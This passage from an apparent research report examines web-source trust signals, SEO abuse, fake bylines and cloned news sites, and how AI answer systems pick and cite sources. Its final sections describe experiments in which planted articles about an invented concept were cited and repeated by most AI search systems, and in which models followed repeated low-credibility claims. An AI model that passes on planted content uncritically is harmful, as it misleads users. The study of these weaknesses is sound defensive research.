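An ordinary reader can't see who else visits a site, so this signal is mainly useful to platforms. Bhadani and colleagues found that when they added audience diversity to a simple recommendation program, it suggested sites with higher NewsGuard scores and predicted people's visits almost as well. They also describe how a site's operator could cheat with fake accounts, either by sending a politically mixed group to his own site or by sending a crowd of partisans to a rival's site to make its audience look narrow. The signal's reliability therefore depends on how well the platform detects fake accounts.

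### Asking ordinary people

A platform can also ask its users which sites they trust. In *Fighting misinformation on social media using crowdsourced judgments of news source quality*, Pennycook and Rand (2019) ran two experiments, in which 1,010 and 970 people rated their trust in 60 news sites. When Democrats and Republicans were given equal weight, their average ratings had a correlation of 0.90 with those of professional fact-checkers.

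That figure is remarkable for people who had never heard of many of the sites. But many of these 60 sites are easy to tell apart, and they are the same ones that the fact-checkers in Lin and colleagues' comparison rated. MIT News suggests crowds would be better at pushing false news down a ranking than at agreeing on the very best sources.

People might also answer differently if their ratings affected what others saw. Epstein, Pennycook and Rand (2020) tested this in *Will the crowd game the algorithm?* by asking 984 Americans to each rate 30 sites from a list of 89. They told half the participants that the results would go to Facebook to help it show more from trusted sites. This group's ratings were slightly more partisan than the other group's, but the two sides' exaggerations canceled out. The correlation with fact-checkers' ratings was 0.88 in this group and 0.87 in the other.

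The balancing matters because Republicans' ratings alone correlated less well with the fact-checkers' (about 0.7) than Democrats' did (0.88 or more). If anyone can rate sites, a campaign can flood the system with fake accounts. Epstein and colleagues therefore recommend that the platform choose the raters, as a pollster would, so that an attacker would need a large number of invitations.

People distrust almost any site they don't recognize, a weakness in crowd ratings that choosing different raters can't fix. Participants recognized only 30% of the sites they saw. On a five-point trust scale, they rated mainstream sites 0.74 points above the rest, but the gap shrank to 0.34 after adjusting for whether they recognized a site. More than half of the crowd's apparent skill may therefore come from recognizing famous names, and a careful but little-known site would get a poor score.

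In 2018, Facebook planned to count only ratings from people who knew the site. This restriction makes the results worse, because many of the people who know a fake news site believe it. Epstein and colleagues suggest showing people individual articles without the source's name and averaging the ratings for each site, which would provide another measure of the site's publishing record. This method might work less well on difficult subjects. *Investigating Differences in Crowdsourced News Credibility Assessment* compared journalism students and paid online workers with experts on 50 articles about climate science, and found that the crowds' performance varied with their politics and with the type of article.

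### What it costs to use a record

A new site has no record, regular audience or reputation, but it can soon be rated on its articles. Eldifrawi and colleagues tested their system on 60 domains, half of them new sites, with articles published after Llama 3.3's release, and it rated 55 correctly. However, someone planning a hoax can first fill a site with true stories, perhaps copied from a real newspaper, and publish the false one once the site has a good rating. Giving more weight to recent articles lowers the rating only after the hoax is published.

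Much of the web lacks a publishing record that a computer can use. Three quarters of the pages in Dong and colleagues' data yielded fewer than five facts each, and only about a fifth of the websites yielded enough to be scored.

Checking a site's record also requires a trustworthy reference. Dong and colleagues used Freebase, a large public database of facts, but could check only 26% of the extracted facts against it. Their model's error in judging which facts were true fell by about half when they used Freebase to set each site's starting score, instead of starting every site at 0.8. Some of that gain may be circular, since Freebase also helped supply the correct answers for the test.

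Any reference also lags behind events. Suppose a mayor resigns at noon and a local paper reports it five minutes later. The database and every older page still name her as mayor, so a program that checks the paper against them would mark its report wrong. The same could happen to a medical site that stops recommending an outdated treatment before the guidelines change.

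## When do trust signals and accuracy come apart?

Google states in its spam policies that it generally presumes a page, even a new one, is about as good as the other pages on its domain. This is a sensible guess when the same people write and edit the whole site, but a poor one when an outsider has paid to put the page there. Many trust signals mislead in this way, because one publisher earned the signal and another is using it. The opposite problem, an accurate source with few trust signals, gets less attention, probably because people don't complain about pages they never saw.

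### Renting space on a respected site

In the search trade, "parasite SEO" means putting pages on an established site so that they rank better than they would elsewhere. Google's examples include a medical site that hosts a low-quality advertising page about the "best casinos", and an educational site that hosts a page of sponsored payday loan reviews, which the reviews' author also distributes to other sites. The casino page benefits from links that people made to the site's medical articles.

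The text of such a page can stay the same while its ranking changes completely. According to Google's *Updating our site reputation abuse policy* (2024), moving the offending pages to another established site may cause the same problem again. Moving them to a new domain is far less likely to break the policy, because the domain has no established reputation to exploit.

The policy dates from March 2024, and Google widened it that November. It doesn't ban outside content. Syndicated news, forums, opinion columns and advertising aimed at a publication's own readers are all acceptable. A page breaks the policy only if the host published it mainly to exploit the host's ranking signals. Since nobody can observe a motive, Google's reviewers look for signs that the host controls the page:

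- whether the design matches the rest of the site
- whether the quality drops below the site's usual standard
- whether anyone accepts responsibility for the content, and whether there is reason to doubt the stated author
- whether the same text appears on other sites

No single factor decides whether Google acts against a page or section. In one of Google's examples, a famous business publication hosts an article linking to a shop for CBD oils (cannabis extracts). The article names no author or editor, the site's menus don't link to it, and its text duplicates the shop's own. Google would probably act against it. Google probably wouldn't act against a news site's new cooking section by a named freelancer who interviews chefs, even if the section earns money from links to grocery stores.

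These are reasonable ways to find out whether a publisher stands behind a page, but not whether the page is true. A newspaper could commission an original, signed and well-designed article about a worthless supplement with little risk of being penalized under this policy.

### The dispute in Europe

News publishers objected that Google was penalizing an ordinary source of income. Many earn money from sponsored sections and from reviews that pay a commission on sales, and a penalty could remove such a section from search almost overnight (Stanciuc, *Google stops demoting EU publishers under its spam policy from Sunday*, 2026). The European Publishers Council made the complaint behind the case, according to The Next Web (2026).

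The European Commission announced an investigation into Google's anti-spam policy on November 13, 2025 (Berry, 2025, *EU launches Google probe over news site suppression claim*). It was acting under the Digital Markets Act, an EU law that requires the largest technology platforms to treat the businesses that depend on them fairly. The Commission said the policy appeared to affect "a common and legitimate way for publishers to monetise their websites" (quoted in JURIST, 2025, *EU launches probe into Google’s anti-spam policy*). A company that breaches the law can be fined up to 10% of its worldwide annual turnover.

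Google partly gave way on August 28, announcing in its *Update to the Site Reputation Policy* (2026) that from August 30 penalties under the policy would no longer affect results for people searching in the European Economic Area (the EU plus Iceland, Norway and Liechtenstein). For those searchers, Google may instead classify the affected section as separate from the main site and rank it on its own merits. The penalty still applies to searches everywhere else, so a page that ranks well in Berlin can be missing from results in Boston.

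Meijer (2026), in *Google changes spam policy in EU to avert antitrust fine*, quotes a Commission spokesman welcoming "the repeal of this policy" and promising to monitor what replaces it. "Repeal" overstates the change, since Google can still stop a section of a site from benefiting from its host's reputation. As of early September, the Commission had apparently not announced a formal end to the investigation.

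Rijo (2026), in *Google drops EEA search penalties under site reputation policy August 30*, distinguishes the two remedies well. A penalty pushes a page below the position it would otherwise have, while separation removes the help it got from its host. ITIF's *Google’s Spam Policy Change Shows the Costs of DMA Compliance* (2026), from an American think tank, treats the change as a loss. But separation seems better for judging accuracy. If outsiders wrote the casino pages, the medical articles were never evidence about them, and Google can correct that mistake without deciding whether the publisher cheated.

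A separated section doesn't lose the host's ranking signals at once, because Google's systems take time to start ranking it independently. Google gives no timetable for this, so a page that needs to attract customers for only a few weeks may succeed before the change takes effect.

### Buying a dead site's links

When the owner of a domain stops paying for it, anyone can register it, and links from other sites still point there. Google (2024) introduced a policy against exploiting this alongside its policy on hosted pages. It covers buying an expired domain and filling it with material of little or no value, mainly to manipulate search rankings. Google's examples are casino pages on a domain once used by an elementary school, medical products for sale on one once used by a medical charity, and affiliate links on one once used by a government agency.

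The Hairpin, an American culture site for women, closed in 2018. Its domain expired in 2023, and a buyer who wanted its reputation turned it into a content farm with AI-written articles, according to Search Engine Journal, which drew on reporting by Wired. The buyer also kept some of the original articles but replaced their writers' bylines with names that had no presence online. The magazine's staff had never seen the AI-written articles, which benefited from existing links to the site.

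Someone who can't buy a respected domain may hack one instead. Google warns that hackers add spam pages to sites and that the existing pages may show no sign of it. An owner who checks only her own articles could miss the spam, and a rating service that reads a few of them probably would too.

### Authors who don't exist

In November 2023 the news site Futurism reported that *Sports Illustrated* had published product reviews under the names of people who didn't exist. One of them, "Drew Ortiz", had a biography about his love of the outdoors and a portrait that was for sale on a website of AI-generated faces. His profile later disappeared, and its address redirected to the profile of another invented writer, "Sora Tanaka".

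The magazine's publisher, the Arena Group, said it had licensed the reviews from AdVon Commerce, an outside company that had assured it humans wrote and edited them. The Arena Group said it had since learned that some writers used pen names, and it ended the partnership. People involved told Futurism that AI had written some of the content. A reader who checked for a named author with a photograph and a biography would have found all three, whether a person or AI wrote the reviews.

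A pen name isn't necessarily deceptive, because a real writer can still answer for work published under one. Ortiz's invented life was deceptive because it gave readers a false reason to trust his opinion of sports equipment. The case shows a lack of accountability, but Futurism's report doesn't establish how many of the reviews were wrong, so their accuracy remains unknown.

The "Margaux Blanchard" case fooled editors as well. Press Gazette, a British trade publication, reported in August 2025 that at least six outlets, including Wired and Business Insider, had taken down articles under that name. Wired's article was about couples who held weddings in the video game Minecraft, and Press Gazette couldn't find the officiant quoted in it.

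Jacob Furedi, the editor of a new magazine, Dispatch, had become suspicious when Blanchard offered him a story about a former mining town in Colorado where investigators supposedly trained with staged deaths. He could find no evidence that the town existed. Wired described another clue in its own account: the writer couldn't supply the details its payment system required and asked for PayPal or a check instead. Wired also admitted that it hadn't properly fact-checked the article.

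Furedi exposed the author by checking the story. Her career would have been a less useful thing to check, because by then a search for her name would have turned up articles in well-known publications, and each outlet that accepted her work made her look more trustworthy to the next.

### Copies of real news sites

Impostors can also copy an entire newspaper. In September 2022 EU DisinfoLab, a research group in Brussels, described a pro-Russian campaign it called Doppelganger, which had cloned at least 17 news outlets, including Germany's *Bild* and Britain's *Guardian*. In September 2024 the US Justice Department seized 32 domains that it tied to the campaign. One imitated the *Washington Post*'s address but ended in .pm instead of .com.

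A clone can get a padlock as easily as any other site and can copy anything on the page, such as the logo, the layout and the name of a real reporter, but it can't copy signals that other people attach to the original domain. The fake address is new and has few incoming links, NewsGuard's rating applies to the real address, and a press association's trust.txt file doesn't list the fake one. These are good reasons for a search engine to rank the clone low, which may be why the campaign relied on social media posts and advertisements to bring in readers.

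Clones of reliable sites can more easily fool people who judge by appearance. One journalist in a study by Heuer and Glassman, described below, counted it in a site's favor if it resembled reliable sites such as the New York Times, as a good clone would.

### Accurate sources with little to show

In 2012 Eliot Higgins, an Englishman with no background in weapons, started a blog under the name Brown Moses and began identifying the arms in videos from the Syrian war. Early the next year he noticed that rebels had weapons from the former Yugoslavia. The New York Times followed this up and reported that Saudi Arabia had paid for arms from Croatia. Higgins's blog would have scored low on a checklist when he started it, because it had a pseudonym instead of a named author, no relevant credentials, no editor and no history. Its strength was that readers could watch the videos and check his reasoning,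 which a program that counts disclosures would not measure.

Higgins is well known because he turned out to be right, and many anonymous blogs about the same war were presumably wrong. But obscure accurate sites seem to be common. In the random check in *Knowledge-Based Trust*, only 20 of the 85 sites that passed had a high PageRank.

Most sites have no rating. Science Feedback's consensus scores cover 24,118 domains, or about one for every 2,000 of the roughly 50 million whose links Kondrup and colleagues mapped. Most unrated sites don't publish news, so nobody would expect them to have a news rating, but a reader with a question about plumbing or tax will often end up on an unrated site.

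Coverage also depends on a site's location and language. The Complexity Science Hub's study of NewsGuard covered more than 11,000 sources in nine countries in Europe, North America and Oceania, an average of over 1,200 per country. Science Feedback's scores cover more than 100 countries but average fewer than 242 domains in each. Wikipedia's list reflects which sources editors of the English edition have debated. Burdisso and colleagues' link-based scores use only English-language articles, so they don't help a reader compare two Swahili newspapers.

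These averages show that a missing rating often reflects the rater's priorities rather than the outlet's conduct. But they hide large differences between countries, and they don't show whether the unrated outlets are accurate. The effect of a missing rating depends on how a researcher or company treats unrated outlets. Lin and colleagues counted every domain missing from the Iffy index as good, whereas people in the crowd experiments distrusted almost any site they didn't recognize.

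### One score for a whole site

Even a correct score for a domain can mislead someone reading one part of it. Suppose a site has 1,000 pages, of which 900 are news and 100 are sponsored health articles. If 2% of the news pages and 32% of the health pages are inaccurate, the site has 18 + 32 = 50 inaccurate pages, an overall error rate of only 5%. A reader of the health section faces more than six times that risk. A reviewer who picked five pages at random would have a 59% chance of seeing no health articles (0.9⁵ ≈ 0.59).

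A newspaper's news and opinion sections can differ in the same way. In July 2020, more than 280 employees of the Wall Street Journal and its parent company, Dow Jones, signed a letter to the publisher complaining that the opinion pages lacked fact-checking and seemed to disregard evidence. The editorial board replied that it wouldn't give in to pressure. The letter gives one department's opinion of another and doesn't measure error rates, but if the signatories were right, a single grade for the paper would understate the accuracy of its news reporting and overstate that of its opinion pages.

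A site can also keep its trust score after the people who earned it have left. NewsGuard aims to review each site once a year, so a site that changes hands just after a review could keep its old rating for most of a year. Links to a site can last much longer, as the Hairpin's did. Wikipedia's editors handle this better by judging CNET separately for different periods, but they can only do this once somebody notices the change.

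Rating each section of a site separately would fix part of this, but it would take much more work and leave fewer articles to judge each section by. Google does this in a limited way by separating hosted pages from the host site, but only after a human review.

### Which signals are hardest to fake?

In *Reliability Criteria for News Websites*, Heuer and Glassman (2024) tried to sort the signals people use by how easily a dishonest publisher could manipulate them. They interviewed 23 members of the state parliament in Bremen, Germany, who stood in for ordinary readers, and 20 journalists at American outlets. Each person explored three live websites for about five minutes each, explained their reasoning aloud, and was free to search elsewhere. The researchers grouped the answers into 11 criteria, then imagined how the operator of an unreliable site might fake each one.

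| Criterion | Politicians who used it | Journalists who used it | Hard to manipulate? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advertisements | 87% | 20% | No |
| Content | 78% | 85% | Yes |
| Writing style | 78% | 55% | No |
| Ownership | 57% | 50% | Unclear |
| Self-description | 52% | 75% | No |
| Website design | 52% | 30% | No |
| Reputation | 48% | 55% | Yes |
| Sources cited | 43% | 60% | Yes |
| Authors | 39% | 90% | Yes |

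Heuer and Glassman also consider political alignment and professional standards hard to manipulate, but their counts for the journalists don't match their percentages on either criterion, so the table omits both. They call ownership easy to manipulate in their text, because a site can publish a false owner, but mark it as difficult to manipulate in their summary table. The text is more convincing, especially as participants rarely verified what a site claimed about its owner.

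The journalists relied less on advertising and design, but their profession may not be the only reason, since they also lived in a different country and looked at different sites. Outside raters had already classified every site in the study as unreliable, so someone who distrusted everything would have judged every site correctly. The study can therefore show which features people use, but not which ones distinguish reliable sites from unreliable ones.

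The classification came from brainstorming, and Heuer and Glassman invite others to test it. The invented authors are a fair test of one entry, authorship, which does badly if it means only a name and a biography. Nine of the 20 journalists objected to anonymous or pseudonymous articles, partly because a reader can't look up the writer's record. A reader applying that standard would have rejected Brown Moses, who wrote under a pseudonym, but accepted Margaux Blanchard, who was invented.

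However, many of the journalists went beyond the byline and looked up where the authors had worked, read about them on Wikipedia or considered what trusted institutions had written about them. One wanted to verify that an author was a real person with a background in journalism. That check would have quickly exposed Drew Ortiz, but it might not have exposed Blanchard, whose articles in real magazines looked like evidence of a career in journalism.

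Authorship is therefore hard to fake only when the checker contacts someone who has met, employed or paid the author. AI has made weaker checks easier to pass, because a fraudster can now produce a portrait, a biography and a dozen sample articles in an afternoon. Heuer and Glassman already considered writing style easy to manipulate, and AI has made it easier.

Signals based on content remain more accurate when sites try to game them. They point out that an unreliable site that tried to score well by covering every side of an issue fairly would become more reliable in the process. But this applies only to the articles the site improves, so a publisher could cover most subjects fairly and still lie about one where lying is profitable.

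### How rewarding a signal weakens it

A dishonest publisher will fake a signal when the gain is larger than the cost of faking it plus the expected penalty. If an invented author costs $5 and brings in $50 of extra advertising, and there is a 2% chance that exposure will cost the site $1,000, the expected cost is $5 + 0.02 × $1,000 = $25, so the site can expect to come out $25 ahead. For a magazine that would lose $1 million if exposed, the expected cost is $20,005, far more than the $50 gain.

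This is a good reason to trust a byline more in a famous magazine than on an unknown site, but it applies only when whoever gains from a fake byline also bears the loss. When a magazine buys its reviews from a contractor, the contractor may gain from inventing an author while the magazine suffers most of the embarrassment.

It takes surprisingly few fakes to ruin a signal. In the invented example of 1,000 pages at the start, 50 were inaccurate, and 30 of those had no named author, along with 285 of the accurate ones. Suppose search engines start to favor pages with named authors, and some publishers respond:

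| What changes | Inaccurate, among pages without a name | Inaccurate, among pages with a name |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 9.5% | 2.9% |
| 15 inaccurate pages invent an author | 5.0% | 5.0% |
| 20 inaccurate pages invent an author | 3.4% | 5.7% |
| 15 inaccurate pages invent an author, and 190 accurate pages name a real one | 13.6% | 3.9% |

With 15 fakes among 1,000 pages, a named author no longer helps predict accuracy, and with 20 it becomes a slight warning sign. So few are enough because only 30 inaccurate pages lacked a named author to begin with. This could be one reason features that predicted accuracy in one health study failed to do so in another, although small samples also explain a good deal of that.

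The last row shows that rewarding a signal can also make it stronger. If most careful publishers who had never bothered with bylines now add real ones, the pages still without a byline deserve more suspicion than before. Whether the signal gets stronger depends on whether careful publishers or hoaxers respond more, and that depends on whether adding a real byline takes less effort than faking one. A careful publisher can name an existing author in a minute, and a hoaxer can now invent one almost as quickly.

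Publishing the rules helps both honest publishers and spammers. The Next Web reported in May that Google seemed willing to make its policy's effect on publishers more transparent, and the current version explains in detail how its reviewers think. An honest newspaper can use this to fix a section that looks detached from the rest of its site, but a spammer can also use it to match the fonts, add an author and have AI reword the copied text. Some of the signs would be harder to fake. In Google's example of an acceptable coupon section, readers can report codes that don't work, and the newspaper handles those complaints like any others.

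## How do AI answer systems choose and weigh their sources?

An AI answer system retrieves web pages and has a language model write an answer from them, usually with citations. Google's AI Overviews, the summaries above its ordinary search results, work this way, and ChatGPT, Perplexity and Microsoft's Copilot can too. Someone using ordinary search results can compare ten sites and decide which to open, but an AI answer system makes most of that choice before the person reads anything.

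### From a question to a cited answer

Companies build these systems differently, but Liu, Hong and colleagues (2026) outline the usual sequence in *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations*:

1. The system rewrites the question as one or more searches.
2. A search engine retrieves candidate pages.
3. A second program, the re-ranker, scores the candidates again for relevance and credibility, and keeps the best.
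4. A language model receives passages from those pages and writes an answer.
5. The system attaches citations, either while the model is writing or afterwards.

A trust signal can enter at any of these steps. Adding "NHS" to a search about a medicine would favor official pages. The search engine applies its own ranking signals, such as links. A company could give the re-ranker a list of source ratings, like those NewsGuard sells to AI companies. A site's name may affect the language model's output if the name appeared in its training data, and the way a passage is written can affect it too. At the last step, a system could cite the more respectable of two pages that agree, which would make the answer look better sourced without changing its text.

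The first step is to search, and the query can vary even when the request stays the same. *Ask Again* (2026) compares repeated answers to the same request, in 400 groups for each system. Perplexity used the same search query for every answer in 298 of its groups, while ChatGPT did so in two. Two people who ask ChatGPT the same thing may therefore get answers based on different searches.

Google's AI Overviews use a custom Gemini model alongside the company's ranking systems and are "built to surface information that is backed up by top web results", according to a company document quoted in *Measuring Google AI Overviews*. If so, the overviews should reflect whatever trust signals the ranking uses. Google also says it shows an overview only when it has high confidence in the quality of the answer, but it doesn't publish the thresholds.

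Liu and colleagues studied ten systems, including ChatGPT and Perplexity, and found that the companies reveal little about how they select citations. *Accuracy and Political Bias of News Source Credibility Ratings* (Yang and Menczer, 2025) cites leaked instructions that seem to tell popular models to consider a source's quality along with its relevance and freshness. The companies haven't confirmed these instructions, and nobody outside the companies knows how a model follows them. Researchers therefore mostly study these systems by asking them questions and examining what they cite.

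### Are the cited sites better than ordinary results?

For *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, a team at Washington University in St. Louis ran 55,393 searches on terms trending in the United States between March 13 and April 21, 2026. Of these, 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview. Searches phrased as questions produced one 64.7% of the time, and other searches 9.5%. More than a third of the overviews were about sports and only 74 were about health, so the sample provides more evidence about sports overviews than about health ones.

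The researchers scored each cited site with Lin and colleagues' merged expert rating, which runs from 0 to 1. Cited pages averaged 0.732, compared with 0.611 for all the ordinary results on the same first pages. A likely reason is that half of the ordinary results, but only 14% of the citations, came from YouTube, Facebook and similar platforms.

But people don't read the whole first page. The comparison looks different when it includes only the results near the top:

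| Ordinary results included | Average rating of cited pages | Average rating of ordinary results |
|---|---|---|
| First result | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| Whole first page | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The average for cited pages changes between rows because each row covers only searches with rated sites on both sides of the comparison. The first search result typically came from a slightly better-rated site than the overview's average source. The overviews' sources were rated higher than the results at the bottom of the page, which few people look at.

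These scores cover only 60% of the citations and 49% of the ordinary results, since the list mainly covers news. The NFL's own website has no rating, for example, although it is presumably a good source on the NFL.

Of the domains that the overviews cited, 29.8% didn't appear on the first page of results. They could still have come from "top web results", because a page might rank near the top for one of Google's rewritten searches without ranking for the words the person typed. The sources missing from the first page had a higher average rating than those on it (0.757 compared with 0.724).

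### Do the cited pages support the claims?

Citation support means that the page cited for a claim contains the information in that claim. To measure it, the same researchers used a language model to split the overviews into 98,020 claims and compare each with the text of all the pages its overview cited.

| Result | Share of claims |
|---|---|
| Clearly supported | 84.6% |
| Supported in vaguer terms | 4.4% |
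| Not mentioned by any cited page | 7.0% |
| Contradicted by a cited page | 2.7% |
| Cited pages disagree with one another | 1.4% |

The last three rows add up to 11.0% before rounding, or about one claim in nine. For instance, one overview described Artemis II as orbiting the Moon, but a page it cited explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit. The average overview contained 13 claims, of which between one and two would be unsupported, although 42% of overviews had no unsupported claims.

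The true share of unsupported claims is probably lower than one in nine. The program couldn't read social media and video pages, and more than half of the missing or contradicted claims came from overviews that cited at least one such page. If those pages supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. Weather forecasts also inflated the figure, because the forecast had often changed by the time the program collected the cited page. The model's verdicts seem reliable, as human reviewers agreed with 98 out of 100.

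The audit measures how faithfully Google summarizes its sources, not how accurate the summaries are, because it didn't check the claims against an independent standard. The two can differ because a cited page can be wrong, and the model may have learned a true but unsupported claim in training. The audit found that source quality was largely independent of whether the sources supported the claims, which suggests that citing better sites wouldn't do much to fix the unsupported ones.

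### A harder test with health questions

Agnoli, Barna and colleagues (2026), in *Does the Citation Matter?*, checked the answers as well. In September 2026 they entered 3,611 questions from HealthBench into Google. HealthBench is OpenAI's collection of realistic health conversations, with doctors' criteria for grading each answer. Google produced an overview for 96.4% of the questions.

A program scored the pages cited by the overviews and the top five ordinary search results on the four JAMA benchmarks and two of the HONcode principles. The cited pages scored lower on four of the six criteria, but the largest gap was only 0.19 standard deviations. The overviews cited more commercial publishers, such as WebMD, while the ordinary results included more hospitals and government agencies. These findings agree fairly well with the earlier audit, which also found that cited sites rated slightly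 below the top five, although Agnoli and colleagues contrast them with that audit's favorable result.

They differ much more on citation support. Agnoli and colleagues estimate that the cited pages supported only 56.7% of the statements with citations, with a plausible range of 45% to 69%. The earlier audit's figure for health was 94.8%. There are at least three reasons for the gap:

- The questions were longer and harder, averaging 44 words.
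- The program that checked support was strict. People who checked a sample of 100 statements judged 67% of them supported, compared with the program's 54%, and the 56.7% estimate already corrects for some of this.
- Agnoli and colleagues compared each statement with the pages cited for that statement, while the earlier audit accepted support from any page in the overview's list.

The stricter rule is closer to what a reader experiences when clicking the citation next to a sentence, while the looser one is better for checking whether the model added anything that isn't in its sources.

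GPT-4.1 then graded the overviews by the doctors' criteria. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and lost most of the rest because of omissions. For 2,065 questions, the doctors had named a specific false or potentially harmful claim to avoid, and 22.2% of the overviews for those questions contained at least one such claim.

None of the trust signals predicted the grades well. The combined score for accuracy and completeness had a correlation of −0.05 with the cited pages' JAMA scores, 0.10 with their HONcode scores, and 0.01 with citation support. The 320 overviews with no citations did about as well as the rest (40.4% of the points, compared with 39.2%).

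Errors by the automated graders would make any real relationship look weaker, but they can't easily explain why uncited answers did just as well. Agnoli and colleagues suggest that Gemini may answer mostly from its training, or that the system may write the answer first and find citations afterwards. Their data can't show which explanation is right. *Ask Again* found something similar in ChatGPT's lists of recommendations. Two lists had an average similarity of 0.82 (where 1 means identical) when ChatGPT used the same search query and cited the same domains, and 0.77 when it cited different domains.

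### Which sites do other systems cite?

Liu and colleagues asked ten AI systems the same 120 questions in March 2026, a quarter each about products, technical facts, news and opinions. They collected 17,211 citations. The table shows six of the systems, the last two of them Chinese:

| System | Citations per question | Most-cited site |
|---|---|---|
| Grok | 52.2 | Reddit |
| ChatGPT | 12.6 | Wikipedia |
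| Google AI | 10.4 | Reddit |
| Perplexity | 10.0 | YouTube |
| Doubao | 14.5 | Toutiao |
| Wenxin | 12.1 | Baijiahao |

On average, two systems shared only about seven of their 20 most-cited sites. Some of the differences have little to do with reliability. Baidu's Wenxin gave 24.4% of its citations to Baidu's own sites, including Baijiahao, almost 14 times the rate on the other systems. ByteDance's Doubao cited ByteDance's sites about as heavily. This may be favoritism, or each company's search engine may have the best access to its own pages.

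The sources cited also depend on the questions asked. Google AI cited Reddit most in Liu and colleagues' study, where half the questions asked for product advice or opinions, which people often discuss on Reddit. In the audit of trending searches, Reddit made up less than 1% of Google AI's citations.

*How Generative AI Disrupts Search* (2026) found that ordinary Google results drew on more of the 10,000 most popular websites, while Gemini drew on more sites outside that group. Gemini and AI Overviews were less likely to use sites that block Google-Extended, the setting that lets publishers keep their pages out of some of Google's AI products, even though AI Overviews can technically still read those pages. If careful publishers block AI more often than careless ones, this would lower the quality of the sources, whatever trust signals the system uses.

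A citation also doesn't show how much of the answer came from that source. *Answer Bubbles* (2026), which examined ChatGPT's search, AI Overviews and Perplexity, found that Wikipedia and long pages had more than their share of influence on the answers, while short pages and government sites had less. Length could explain part of this, since a long page contains more to summarize.

### How well do language models rate websites?

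A model that has learned which sites are reliable could use that information when it reads their pages. To test whether models have learned this, Yang and Menczer gave nine 2024 models from OpenAI, Google and Meta only the addresses of 7,523 news sites and asked them to rate each site's credibility from 0 to 1. Eldifrawi and colleagues' system, by contrast, received only the articles.

The models' ratings had an average Spearman correlation of 0.79 with one another but only 0.50 with Lin and colleagues' merged expert ratings. As a rough comparison, plain PageRank had a correlation of 0.54 with NewsGuard's scores in Burdisso and colleagues' test, which covered only 85 sites.

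Yang and Menczer think the models mostly summarize descriptions of each outlet in their training data. Much of that data is probably the same across models, so the nine models' matching ratings are not independent. If Yang and Menczer are right, a model's rating is closer to a measure of an outlet's reputation than to a check of its accuracy.

Larger models in each family were more likely than smaller ones to decline to rate an unfamiliar site instead of guessing. Five of the nine models mistook aldf.com, the American Lyme Disease Foundation's site, for that of the Animal Legal Defense Fund. Declining is better than guessing, but an answer system that has retrieved pages from an unfamiliar site still has to decide how much weight to give them.

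Yang and Menczer also compared ratings of 2,683 sites whose American audiences lean left or right. Seven of the nine models rated left-leaning sites more generously, relative to the experts, than right-leaning ones. The other two, GPT-4 and o1-mini, showed no statistically significant lean, although the paper's abstract attributes a liberal bias to all nine. Telling a model to answer as a Republican reversed the lean, and telling it to answer as an independent reduced it.

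This test treats the expert ratings as neutral. If those ratings already favor the left, as conservative critics say, the models lean further left than the test shows, and if they score left-leaning sites too low, the models lean left less than it shows.

The tested models are about two years old, and current ones may do better. A live system can also look up an outlet it doesn't recognize. But larger models within each family weren't consistently more accurate, so improvement isn't guaranteed.

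### What sways a model when sources conflict?

A model may rate one site above another and still follow the lower-rated one when the two disagree. Wan and colleagues (2024) tested what models follow in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* They gave models a yes-or-no question with two real paragraphs, one supporting each answer. They repeated this with many pairs and calculated each paragraph's win rate, which is the share of its pairings in which the model gave the answer it supported.

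Relevance to the question mattered far more than signs of credibility, such as scientific references or a neutral tone. When asked which paragraphs were convincing, the models gave answers that hardly matched the win rates.

While Wan and colleagues looked at features of the text, Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, changed only the name of the source. They wrote pairs of tables about fictional people, buildings and products that differed in one fact, such as a date of birth, so the answer could not have been in any model's training data. They attributed each table to an invented government agency, newspaper, private person or social media user.

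They measured how much the labels shifted the model's answer. Suppose a model gives the first table's date a 50% chance of being right when neither table has a source. If the chance rises to 60% when the first table comes from a civil registry and the second from a social media user, the labels have shifted it by 10 percentage points. They showed each pair in both orders because models tend to favor an answer based on its position.

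Across 13 openly available models, government agencies were preferred most, then newspapers, then individuals and social media users. Eleven of the 13 ranked both government agencies and newspapers above both individuals and social media users. All 13 also tended to prefer newspapers with a larger circulation and accounts with more followers. An individual's academic title had only a weak effect.

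This is consistent with Wan and colleagues' findings. The tables in each pair were equally relevant, so a label could determine the choice. On the web, a forum post may answer the exact question while a government page covers it only in passing, and the experiment doesn't show which one an AI system would choose.

Models often switched to the less credible sources' version when it appeared more than once. This is a serious weakness on the web, where sites often copy one another. Developers can reduce it with extra training, which cut the effect of repetition by up to 79% while preserving at least 72% of the original preference for better sources.

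The models here were small or medium-sized, released in 2024 and 2025, and much less capable than those in today's leading products. Live systems may also discount a passage that contradicts what the model already learned. In *From Evidence to Belief* (2025), evidence pointing away from the correct answer tended to lower models' confidence, but the change wasn't statistically significant.

### An invented concept

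Liu and colleagues also tested what happens when the only sources are false. They made up the "Cactus Gravity Protocol", supposedly a way to prevent a problem in spacecraft fuel tanks, and posted articles about it on public sites that the AI systems often cited. Eight of the ten systems, all except Qwen and DeepSeek, cited the articles within seven days.

Two other topics did much worse. One was an invented keyboard. The other was the real debate over whether AI will replace junior programmers within five years, to which the researchers added an invented statistic.

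| Topic | Systems that cited the articles | Answers citing them | Answers repeating an invented detail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented concept | 8 of 10 | 62.9% | 32.2% |
| Junior programmers | 3 of 10 | 18.8% | 3.5% |
| Invented keyboard | 3 of 10 | 36.4% | 4.7% |

The percentages cover only the systems that cited the articles, starting from the day each system first cited one. Across all ten systems and three topics over the whole week, 17.5% of answers cited one of the articles and 7.5% repeated an invented detail.

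Competition from other pages is a plausible explanation for this pattern. Nobody else had written about the Cactus Gravity Protocol, so a search could find nothing better, while thousands of pages discuss programmers' jobs. Questions about which keyboard to buy can also bring up plenty of real keyboards. The topics differed in other ways too, so competition may not be the whole explanation.

In another test with ten more invented topics, three to eight systems cited the articles on each of nine topics. No system cited the articles on the tenth, a scented storage box. Liu and colleagues counted citations and repeated details but did not measure whether the answers endorsed them, so some answers may have warned that the evidence was thin.

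The site where an article appeared made a large difference. For five obscure travel destinations, the researchers put one article on a site that AI systems often cited and a matching one on a site they rarely or never cited. The article on the often-cited site showed up earlier every time. In the most extreme case, 40 articles on a self-hosted blog got no citations in a week.

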